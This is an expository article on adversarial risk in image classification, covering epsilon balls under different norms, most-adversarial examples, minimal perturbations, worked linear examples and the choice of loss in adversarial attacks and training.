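# Adversarial risk: the expected worst-case loss within an epsilon ball

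## Loss, risk and small perturbations

Adversarial risk measures how badly a classifier performs when someone may alter each of its inputs slightly. The idea comes from machine learning, and most of the work on it concerns programs that recognise images. An ordinary test averages a classifier's mistakes over unaltered inputs, whereas adversarial risk averages the worst result that any change up to a fixed size could produce on each input. The researcher picks this size limit, called epsilon (ε), in advance.

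### Classifiers, losses and risk

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier's input is a list of pixel brightness values, and the label names what the picture shows. Three image datasets are common in this research. MNIST holds handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers each. CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat and truck. Each has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet photographs are larger, and networks usually receive them as 150,528 numbers. Below, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label and $f$ is the classifier.

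Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and output the most probable one. A loss function, $L(f, x, y)$, measures how badly the classifier $f$ does on an input $x$ with correct label $y$, with larger values for worse results. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It is easy to interpret but awkward to train with, because training makes many tiny adjustments to the classifier, and a tiny adjustment almost always leaves the 0-1 loss unchanged. The loss then gives no information about which adjustment to make next.

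People usually train classifiers with a smooth stand-in for the 0-1 loss, called a surrogate loss. The most common is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01, and it has no upper limit. With two labels, cross-entropy is also called the logistic loss. If the label $y$ is −1 or +1, and the score $s$ is positive when the classifier favours +1, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$. When a classifier picks the wrong label, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. A value below 0.69 therefore guarantees a correct answer, but a higher value does not guarantee a wrong one. With ten classes, for example, a classifier can be right while giving the correct label a probability of only 0.4.

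The data distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, is the probability law that governs which pairs $(x, y)$ turn up. Risk is the expected loss under that law:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[L(f, x, y)]$$

Nobody can write down the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ for photographs of cats, so in practice one estimates the risk by averaging the loss over a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. This works well with the 0-1 loss. If the true error rate is 5%, the estimate from a random test set of 10,000 images is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. If the loss has no upper limit, however, the variance of the estimate can be arbitrarily large, as *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out.

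### What an average leaves out

The same researchers had a more basic worry that a model with low risk may still do arbitrarily badly at any given data point. Risk is an expectation, which weights each input by its probability, so inputs that rarely occur naturally contribute almost nothing, however wrong the classifier is about them.

The neglected inputs matter because they lie close to ordinary ones. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) examined an assumption that most people in the field had made without stating it. They had assumed that a classifier that labels an image correctly will also label everything very near it correctly, because a tiny change to a picture does not alter what it shows. Using an optimisation procedure to search for exceptions, Szegedy and colleagues found a barely visible change that produced a wrong label for every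 sample they tried, in every network they studied. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". One batch consisted of pictures that AlexNet, the network whose success on ImageNet in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning, had labelled correctly before they were altered. It labelled all the altered versions "ostrich".

Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes tailored to a network, even when the noise is larger. In one experiment, a small digit-recognising network had a test error of 1.64%. Tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it mislabel every digit in the training set. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%. The mislabelled inputs are close to the original digits but so sparse that random sampling rarely finds one, which is why testing on randomly drawn data misses them.

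Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give an example simple enough to follow completely. They trained a classifier with the logistic loss to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above or below a threshold. On unaltered digits it was wrong 1.6% of the time. When they moved every pixel by 0.25, again on the scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction pushed the total towards the wrong side, the error rate rose to 99%. A shift of that size is visible, but MNIST pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink", and people read the altered digits without difficulty. The classifier fails because several hundred modest changes all push the same sum the same way. For a model this simple, moving the pixels like this is exactly the worst change the limit of 0.25 permits.

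More than a decade of work has reduced the problem without removing it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a network trained in the standard way that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none once an attacker may make small changes. Networks built to withstand such changes do much better under attack but are less accurate on unaltered images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives new measurements, on a sample of 1,000 images, for some of the ImageNet entries in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for these networks. One of the stronger networks measured labeled 75.0% of the unaltered images correctly and 53.6% after a standard set of attacks.

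Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that adversarial examples should not be surprising. Training minimises the average loss on data from $\mathcal{D}$, and since that objective includes no adversary, there is no reason to expect training to protect against one. This explains why training fails to rule out adversarial examples, but researchers still disagree about why they exist so close to practically every image.

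Worst-case risk, at the other extreme, is the largest loss over every input that can occur. Uesato and colleagues give two reasons why it is infeasible to compute. The search would have to cover a space whose volume grows exponentially with the number of pixels. It would also require the correct label of every point in that space, which is what the classifier is meant to predict. Adversarial risk is a compromise that searches for the worst case only near examples with known labels, where the same label can be used, and averages the results.

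### Norms, balls and the budget of 8/255

Defining a neighbourhood requires a way to measure changes to an input. The difference between an altered input $x'$ and the original $x$ is $\delta = x' - x$, a list with one entry $\delta_i$ per pixel value. A norm reduces this list to a single number that measures its size. Three norms are common.

| Norm | Size of the change | What a limit of ε means | Shape of the ball |
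|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$, the largest single change | No value moves by more than ε | A cube |
| l2 | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, ordinary straight-line distance | The altered image lies within distance ε | A round ball |
| l1 | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$, the total of all changes | All the changes together add up to at most ε | A diamond, in two dimensions |

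A perturbation that changes three values by 0.03, −0.01 and 0.02 has an l-infinity norm of 0.03, an l2 norm of about 0.037 and an l1 norm of 0.06.

The epsilon ball around $x$ is the set of all inputs whose distance from $x$ is at most ε under the chosen norm. Only the l2 ball is round. For the same ε, the l1 ball fits inside the l2 ball, which fits inside the l-infinity ball, so an epsilon means little without its norm. The norm also affects which changes are allowed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l1 limit of 1 is enough to turn one value from black to full brightness. An l-infinity limit of 0.03 forbids that but lets every value in the image shift at once. Many attacks also require the altered values to stay within the range a real image can have.

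Salvatore and colleagues note that the most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore allows each red, green and blue value of each pixel to rise or fall by up to eight steps, independently of the others. For example, a value of 100 can change to anything from 92 to 108. Some papers skip the rescaling and write the same budget as ε = 8.

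Changes of up to 8/255 per value are hard to see. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked people whether images had been changed in this way. Their subjects almost always missed the smallest changes and detected larger ones with only moderate consistency. The same budget looks larger in other norms. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by the full 8/255, the change has an l2 norm of 1.74 and an l1 norm of 96. Each value has up to 17 permitted settings, so the ball contains something like $10^{3780}$ distinct storable images, and an ordinary test tries only one of them.

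### The formula for adversarial risk

With these pieces in place the definition fits on a line:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f, x', y)\Big]$$

The adversarial risk of a classifier is the largest loss it incurs anywhere in the epsilon ball around an input, averaged over the distribution of input-label pairs.

For a fixed classifier and a single pair, such as a photograph of a cat with the label "cat", the innermost term, $L(f, x', y)$, is the loss at an altered version of the photograph. The label is still the original $y$, so the definition assumes that no change within the ball turns the cat into something else. The maximum is the largest loss over all altered versions in the ball, and an input where it occurs is called the most-adversarial example. Only this largest loss counts, so with the 0-1 loss, one misclassified image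 among the $10^{3780}$ in the ball gives the same result as if all of them were misclassified. The expectation averages these largest losses over the data distribution.

Suppose a test set has four images and the classifier labels all of them correctly, but the balls around three of them each contain an image it mislabels. The estimated risk is then 0 and the estimated adversarial risk is 3/4. For the classifier of 3s and 7s, with ε = 0.25 in the l-infinity norm, the two figures are 0.016 and 0.99.

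The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker may pick a different change for each image. If the order were swapped, the attacker would have to apply the same change to every image, which can never do more damage and usually does less. If ε is 0, the ball contains only $x$, and adversarial risk equals ordinary risk.

This quantity has several names. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses "adversarial loss" for the maximum loss at one input and "global adversarial loss" or "adversarial risk" for its expectation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made minimising this expectation the standard way to think about training, uses "adversarial loss" for both the maximum and the whole objective. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) uses "adversarial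 expected risk" for the expectation and "adversarial empirical risk" for the average over a finite sample. "Robust risk" is also common. Some of the names reflect differences in definition. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) compares versions in which the attacker moves each input by a fixed rule, moves it at random, or shifts the data distribution as a whole. In that order, each version gives a risk at least as large as the one before.

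*Adversarial loss* means the largest loss in the ball around one input, and *adversarial risk* means the expectation of that loss over the data distribution. Adversarial risk also depends on the choice of $L$, so *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses separate terms for adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss and under a smooth surrogate. Under the 0-1 loss, adversarial risk is the frequency of failure, called the *adversarial error*, and one minus the adversarial error is the *robust accuracy*. The 53.6% quoted above is an estimate of robust accuracy, and it is probably too high because an attack can miss a point in the ball that the model misclassifies.

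OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The formula for adversarial risk doesn't include intent, so here an *adversarial example* is any input in the epsilon ball that the classifier gets wrong, however it was produced. A ball may contain many adversarial examples or none. If the loss is 0-1 or continuous, the ball always contains a most-adversarial example, even when the classifier makes no mistakes in it.

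## The most-adversarial example in a neighbourhood

In their survey, Xu and colleagues write the most-adversarial example for an input $x$ as

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f, x', y)$$

The adversarial loss is the loss at that point, $L(f, x_{\text{adv}}, y)$.

Two years before that survey, Mądry and colleagues noted that nobody can be certain a given attack finds the "most adversarial" example. An attack here is any procedure that searches the ball for a damaging input. The loss at any input it finds is a lower bound on the adversarial loss. If one image in the ball has a loss of 3, the largest loss is at least 3. Showing that it is exactly 3 requires a proof that no other image has a higher loss, and a CIFAR-10 ball at the usual budget contains about $10^{3780}$ images. This proof takes a few lines for very simple classifiers but is usually infeasible for neural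 networks, so most published figures are based on the worst point found.

### Largest loss or smallest change

There is another way to look for trouble near an input. To find the most-adversarial example, one fixes the size of the change and looks for the largest loss. One can instead fix the outcome, a wrong label, and look for the smallest change that produces it. Xu and colleagues call this the minimal perturbation:

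$$\delta_{\min} = \arg\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne y$$

The robustness radius of an input $x$ is the size of its smallest adversarial perturbation, $r(x) = \|\delta_{\min}\|$. The radius is 0 if the classifier already gets $x$ wrong.

The ball around $x$ contains an adversarial example exactly when $r(x) \le \varepsilon$. Once we know the radius $r(x)$, we can therefore tell whether an adversarial example exists for any $\varepsilon$, whereas we have to recompute the adversarial loss for each $\varepsilon$. However, the radius doesn't describe what happens beyond the nearest error, such as how confident the classifier becomes in the wrong label.

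*AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, divides them into fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. It describes the minimum-norm problem as more complex because the attack has to find an error and then shrink the change that caused it. When either kind of attack misses the best solution, the classifier looks more robust than it is. A fixed-budget attack that misses the worst point reports too small a loss. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a minimum-norm attack returns a distance that can only equal or exceed the true minimum.

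### Linear classifiers, where the answer is exact

Suppose there are two labels, −1 and +1, and the classifier predicts +1 when its score, $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, is positive. Here $w$ holds one weight per input value, $w \cdot x$ is the sum of each value times its weight, and $b$ is a constant. The margin, $m = y\,s(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label, is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. A score of exactly zero counts as an error.

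Adding a change $\delta$ to the input turns the margin into $m + y\,(w\cdot\delta)$. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, falls as the margin rises, so the most-adversarial example is the point with the smallest margin. Under the l-infinity norm, each $\delta_i$ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others. The margin is smallest when the attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction that increases the loss, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_i|$ for each value. The total drop is $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$.

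For other norms, the same argument runs through the dual norm of $w$, which is the most that a change of size 1 can add to the score:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1} w\cdot u \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[m + y\,(w\cdot\delta)\big] = m - \varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

The l-infinity and l1 norms are duals of each other, and the l2 norm is its own dual. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) derives the formula for every ball in this family from Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the same shift gives the worst case after any nondecreasing function is applied to the score. The margin reaches zero when $\varepsilon = m/\|w\|_*$, so this ratio is the robustness radius of a correctly classified input.

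A linear classifier with $w = (2,-1)$ and $b = 0$ gives the input $x = (1,1)$ a score of 2 − 1 = 1. The true label is $y = +1$, so the classifier is right, with a margin of 1 and a logistic loss of 0.313. The l1 norm of $w$ is 3, so under the l-infinity norm the worst margin is $1 - 3\varepsilon$. With ε = 0.2, the most-adversarial example is (0.8, 1.2), where the margin is 0.4 and the loss is 0.513. The classifier is still right at this point, so the ball contains no adversarial example, even though it has a most-adversarial one. With ε = 0.4, the worst point is (0.6, 1.4), where the margin is −0.2, the loss is 0.798 and the predicted label is wrong. The minimal perturbation has size 1/3, between these two budgets, and moves $x$ to (2/3, 4/3), where the score is zero.

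The other norms give different worst points for the same classifier and the same ε:

| Norm of the ball | Dual norm of $w$ | Most-adversarial example at ε = 0.4 | Margin there | Logistic loss there | Robustness radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 3 | (0.6, 1.4) | −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.333 |
| l2 | 2.24 | (0.64, 1.18) | 0.11 | 0.642 | 0.447 |
| l1 | 2 | (0.6, 1) | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.5 |

At an epsilon of 0.4, only the l-infinity attacker succeeds, because it can move both values by the full 0.4. The best l2 attack moves each value in proportion to its weight, so the first value moves twice as far as the second. The best l1 attack moves only the value with the largest weight, by the full 0.4.

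Within a single norm, the most-adversarial example and the minimal perturbation lie in the same direction here and differ only in length. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) finds the same for general classifiers after replacing them with a linear approximation near $x$. A fixed-budget change may be too small to alter the label, whereas the minimal perturbation alters it by construction but may be large enough for a person to notice.

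The gap between tailored changes and random noise also follows from the formula. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 inputs, as for an MNIST digit, and every weight has the same size $a$. Moving each pixel by ε in the worst direction lowers the margin by $784\,\varepsilon a$. Moving each pixel up or down by ε at random typically changes the margin by only about $28\,\varepsilon a$, which is 28 times smaller, because most of the changes cancel and their sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

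A lower adversarial loss does not always indicate a more robust model, contrary to a comment by Xu and colleagues. In the example, multiplying both weights by 10, so that $w = (20,-10)$, leaves every input's label and the l-infinity radius of 1/3 unchanged. But the logistic loss at the most-adversarial example drops from 0.513 to 0.018 for ε = 0.2 and rises from 0.798 to 2.13 for ε = 0.4. The loss changes because a surrogate loss depends on the size of the scores as well as the position of the boundary. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) avoids this problem by defining "margin" as the distance to the boundary, and takes the linear classifier with the largest margin to be the most robust.

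### Does a maximiser exist, and where is it?

A continuous loss reaches its maximum on the epsilon ball if the ball includes its surface, because the ball is then closed and bounded. Without the surface, there may be no maximiser. Xu and colleagues include the surface when they define the most-adversarial example, with $\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$, but leave it out when they define the adversarial loss, with $\|x'-x\|<\varepsilon$.

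The classifier with weights (2, −1) shows why, if we take the loss to be minus the margin, which is the linear function $x'_2 - 2x'_1$. With ε = 0.4 in the l-infinity norm, the loss is 0.2 at the corner (0.6, 1.4), but the open ball excludes that corner because it lies on the surface. At any point inside the open ball, one can increase the loss by lowering the first value slightly without leaving the ball. The loss therefore gets arbitrarily close to 0.2, but no point in the open ball attains a maximum.

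For a continuous loss, this is only a slip of notation. One can replace the maximum with the supremum, the smallest number that no loss in the ball exceeds, and the open and closed balls give the same value. With the 0-1 loss, they can give different values. If ε is exactly 1/3 in the example, the closed ball contains a single error, at the corner (2/3, 4/3), and the open ball contains none, so the adversarial loss is 1 for the closed ball and 0 for the open ball. There are finitely many stored images, so a worst one always exists among them, but the strict inequality would still cut a budget of eight brightness steps to seven.

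The maximiser may not be unique. Under the 0-1 loss, all the misclassified points in a ball tie. If there are none, every point ties, and the unaltered input is itself a most-adversarial example. Smooth losses can also produce ties. If the second weight of a linear classifier is 0, the second input value doesn't affect the loss, so every point along a whole edge of the l-infinity ball maximises it.

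In practice, trained networks have near-ties for the highest loss in a ball. Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and searched for the highest loss from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around each image. The final losses for an image were tightly clustered, but the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball. The loss also dipped along the straight line between two of them, so these were separate peaks. The researchers acknowledge that every search could have missed an isolated higher peak.

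Ties for the highest loss complicate training, which tries to lower the adversarial loss by adjusting the model's parameters. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) explains that the adversarial loss is differentiable in the parameters when the maximiser is unique, but may have no single well-defined gradient when there are several. Suppose two tied points have losses $1+\theta_1+2\theta_2$ and $1+\theta_1-2\theta_2$, and both parameters start at 0. A step against the gradient of the first loss, to (−0.1, −0.2), lowers that loss by 0.5 but raises the other by 0.3, so the worst-case loss rises. A step of any other size in the same direction would also raise it. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample of this kind to the claim by Mądry and colleagues that the gradient at one maximiser is enough to lower the adversarial loss.

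The most-adversarial example can lie inside the ball rather than on its surface. For a linear classifier it is always on the surface, but a network can misclassify a small region inside the ball. Suppose the input is a single number, $x = 0$, with correct label +1, and the score is $|x'-0.3| - 0.1$, which a network with two hidden neurons can compute. The classifier is wrong only between 0.2 and 0.4, and the loss peaks at 0.3. For ε = 0.5, the most-adversarial example is therefore 0.3, and the classifier is right at both ends of the ball.

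Attacks on real networks mostly ignore such pockets. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) restricts its l-infinity searches to the corners of the ball, where every value moves by the full ε, on the grounds that strong attacks nearly always use their entire budget. This is good evidence of where attacks end up but weaker evidence of where the true maximisers are, since an attack that follows the slope of the loss tends to reach the edge anyway.

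### When the largest loss is a right answer

With two labels and a linear score, the choice of loss hardly matters, because every loss that strictly decreases as the margin increases has the same maximisers. The choice matters much more with three or more labels, because the most-adversarial example under cross-entropy may be an input the classifier gets right, even though the same ball contains inputs it gets wrong.

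An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can pick an image that the classifier still labels correctly, even when a misclassified one is within reach. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten labels, the first of which is correct, and two altered images that the attacker can reach. On one image, the classifier's probabilities are 0.11 for the correct label, 0.09 for the second and 0.1 for each of the rest. The classifier still chooses the correct label, but its low probability gives a cross-entropy of 2.21. On the other image, the probabilities are 0.49, 0.51 and eight zeros, so the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is 0.71. The attacker therefore picks the first image.

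Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label, whereas the classifier's decision depends on whether another label has a higher probability. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) show in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that, with $K$ labels, a correct prediction can have a cross-entropy of up to $\log K$, while a wrong one can have a cross-entropy as low as $\log 2$, about 0.69. The two ranges overlap from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten labels, and from 0.69 to 6.91 for the 1,000 labels of ImageNet. They don't overlap for two labels, so an attacker who finds the maximum cross-entropy in the ball will find an error whenever the ball contains one.

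The ten-label example does not establish that a real ball would contain both images, so Robey and colleagues also work through a complete case with three labels and two input values. The scores are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, the first label is correct, and the attacker can move the input (0, −1) by at most 0.8 in l2 distance. The scores start at 1, 0 and 0. Cross-entropy is largest at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0. Moving there uses the full distance and brings the correct score closer to both of the others, but the label does not change. Moving diagonally to (0.57, −0.43) instead gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier picks the third label. Yet the cross-entropy at this misclassified point is 0.920, lower than the 0.970 at (0, −0.2), where the classifier is still right.

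The minimal perturbation in this example is also diagonal and has length 0.71. For every budget from 0.71 up to 1, the ball contains misclassified points, but the point that maximises cross-entropy is classified correctly. Xu and colleagues describe the most-adversarial example as the point where the model is most likely to be fooled, which is not true here.

A trained network can also have a higher loss on an image it classifies correctly than on one it misclassifies. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within 8/255 of the original. On the first, the network assigns 30.3% probability to the correct label and 20.2% to its closest rival, so it classifies the image correctly, with a loss of 1.196. On the second, the correct label gets 34.7% and a rival gets 57.5%, so the image is misclassified, but the loss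 is only 1.057. Neither version is necessarily the true maximiser, but an attack that kept the one with the higher loss would discard the one that fooled the network.

It is harder to tell how often this makes an attack less effective. Le and colleagues ran the same search on several networks with different losses. On a network for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the search left 33.6% of images correctly classified when it maximised cross-entropy, and 28.9% when it maximised a loss based on the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels. The difference was 2.0 percentage points on an ImageNet network and 0.8 on a CIFAR-10 network. Some of this may reflect how easily the search can maximise each loss, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the maximisers themselves.

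### Different goals for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues' remedy is to go through the wrong labels one at a time. A wrong label $j$ has a lead over the correct label $y$ of $s_j(x+\eta) - s_y(x+\eta)$, where $s_j$ is the classifier's score for label $j$. For each wrong label, the attacker looks for the change $\eta$ within the budget that makes this lead as large as possible. With ten labels this takes nine searches. The attacker then keeps the change with the largest lead. If that lead is positive, the altered input is an adversarial example. If even the largest lead is negative, the ball contains none.

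In the three-label case, this method finds the diagonal move to (0.57, −0.43) and its mirror image, which tie. Unlike the 0-1 loss, the lead varies smoothly with the input, so an attacker can follow its slope. Maximising the lead solves the original problem exactly, provided the search finds the true maximum for each label. On a neural network, the searches can stop at a lower peak, where a negative lead does not rule out an adversarial example elsewhere in the neighbourhood. Mądry's concern about certainty therefore applies to this attack as it does to the others.

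The same change of goal alters training. The usual formulation is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker picks the altered input with the largest loss, and the defender adjusts the classifier's parameters, $\theta$, to make that same loss small. Robey and his co-authors give the players separate objectives, hence the title of their paper:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta,\, x+\eta^*,\, y)\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \eta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y}\ \big[s_j(x+\eta)-s_y(x+\eta)\big]$$

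The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but the attacker maximises the lead. This is because cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$ is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. Lowering the bound helps the defender, since the error rate can never exceed it, but raising it does not necessarily help the attacker, because the 0-1 loss can stay at zero.

Robey and colleagues go further and say that the usual substitution of a surrogate "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". This is too strong. As Mądry and colleagues had argued, a small enough adversarial loss does guarantee that no allowed change fools the network: if the largest cross-entropy in the ball is below 0.69, every point in it gets the right label. What the separate objectives offer is a tighter bound. Provided the attacker finds the true maximum,

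$$\mathbf{1}[\text{the ball contains an error}] \;\le\; \frac{L(f, x+\eta^*, y)}{\log 2} \;\le\; \frac{\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f, x+\eta, y)}{\log 2}$$

The first inequality holds because $x+\eta^*$ is an error whenever the ball contains one, and every error has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$. The second holds because no point in the ball can have a loss above the maximum. Ordinary adversarial training is meant to minimize the right-hand term by training the network on the altered inputs that an attack finds. In the three-label example, the middle term is 1.33 and the right-hand term is 1.40, while in the ten-label example they are 1.03 and 3.18.

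Robey and colleagues tested both halves of the idea on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They compared their attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench rankings. On nine leading networks of the time, BETA's estimates of robust accuracy were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's. For the strongest network, BETA estimated 70.78% and AutoAttack 70.69%. BETA ran about five times faster on average. An existing attack that also targets particular wrong labels matched or slightly outperformed BETA on all nine networks, so the experiment supports the choice of objective more than it supports BETA itself.

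A training experiment compared ResNet-18 networks by attacking each in several ways and recording the lowest accuracy that any attack produced. Adversarial training often suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines. Ordinary adversarial training peaked at 43.6% and ended at 39.5%, while training against BETA, with the same ten search steps, peaked at 44.3% and ended at 44.1%. The peaks are close, so the benefit of BETA lies mainly in avoiding the later decline, which practitioners can also do by stopping training early. BETA also needs more computing time, because the number of searches per image grows with the number of labels and would reach 999 for ImageNet.

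A later experiment supports this. In five adversarial training methods, Liu and colleagues replaced the search for altered inputs with one that first lowers the correct label's probability and then widens another label's lead over it. With the same number of search steps, the average error rate under attack fell by 2.2 percentage points and the error rate on unaltered images by 2.0.

Switching to the lead helps find one classifier's errors within a ball, but a smooth loss is still not a reliable way to rank classifiers. Le and colleagues prove that only the 0-1 loss, and versions of it rescaled or shifted by a fixed amount for each label, are guaranteed to rank classifiers in the same order as their worst-case error rates. Cross-entropy and the lead both lack this guarantee. Even with two labels, where maximising cross-entropy does find the errors, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary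 Classification* notes that for some unusual data distributions a convex surrogate can approach its minimum while the adversarial error does not.

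## Adversarial risk and what it says about robustness

The largest loss in a ball and the smallest change that causes an error both describe a single input. To describe a classifier as a whole, one can average either of them over the data distribution. Averaging the largest loss gives the adversarial risk. Averaging the robustness radius gives what Xu and colleagues call "global robustness":

$$\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[r(x)]$$

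A robust classifier should have a low adversarial risk and a large mean radius. These measures are closely related, but they can rank two classifiers in opposite orders.

An advantage of the mean radius is that it doesn't require choosing a budget or a loss function, although it still depends on the norm. A mean radius of 0.4 is neither large nor small in itself, so it needs a reference point. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compares it with the average change needed to turn one training example into another from the opposite class. By that standard, a classifier is not robust if its mean radius is far smaller than that average.

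### The mean radius as an area

Under the 0-1 loss, the adversarial loss at an input is 1 if the ball contains an error and 0 otherwise. The ball contains an error exactly when $r(x)\le\varepsilon$, so taking the expectation gives

$$\text{adversarial error}(\varepsilon) = \Pr[r(x)\le\varepsilon], \qquad \text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \Pr[r(x)>\varepsilon]$$

The adversarial error at ε is therefore the share of inputs whose radius is at most ε. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) describes the same quantity geometrically. For each label, it takes the region of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and thickens it by ε in every direction. The adversarial error is the probability that an input lands in the thickened region for its label.

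The curve of robust accuracy against ε never rises. It starts at the ordinary accuracy, because inputs that are already misclassified have a radius of 0, and every later drop comes from inputs that the classifier gets right when they are unaltered. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting such curves instead of the error at a single ε.

The mean radius is the area under this curve:

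$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \int_0^\infty \Pr[r(x)>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon = \int_0^\infty \text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

A test set of four images shows why. An image with a radius of 0.4 counts as robust at every budget from 0 up to 0.4, so it contributes a strip of height 1/4 and width 0.4 to the area. The four strips add up to the sum of the radii divided by four, which is the mean radius.

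These identities require both measures to use the same norm and the same limits on pixel values. The ball must also include its surface, and a smallest error must exist. A smallest error may not exist when a score of exactly zero counts as one of the two labels. Suppose the classifier assigns a zero score to −1, and two inputs with opposite labels both lie exactly 1/3 from the boundary. With a budget of 1/3, an attacker can make the classifier mislabel the +1 input by moving it onto the boundary, but the −1 input is still classified correctly there and has to move slightly past it. This affects the adversarial error only at budgets that exactly equal the radius of a noticeable share of inputs. The area doesn't change, since single points on the horizontal axis have no width.

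More seriously, the radius is infinite if no change, however large, makes the classifier wrong. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" mislabels 90% of the images, but no attack can make it mislabel a cat, so each cat image has an infinite radius, which makes the mean infinite. The integral also includes budgets large enough to turn a cat into a truck, where keeping the original label no longer makes sense.

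Some authors define the radius using the classifier's own answer instead of the correct label. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) define it as the distance from the original input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, whether or not the original label was right. They call the share of inputs whose radius is at most ε the "adversarial frequency". For the program that always answers "cat", this frequency is 0 at every ε, while the adversarial error is 0.9. The two figures agree if the classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs.

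### How the budget changes the ranking

Suppose two classifiers each face the same four inputs. Classifier A has radii of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and classifier B has a radius of 0.4 on all four. A is more robust by mean radius (0.5 versus 0.4), but which classifier has the lower adversarial error depends on the budget. At a budget of 0.3, an attacker can fool A on two inputs and B on none, so the adversarial errors are 0.5 for A and 0 for B. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can still fool A on only two inputs but can fool B on all four, so the errors are 0.5 and 1.

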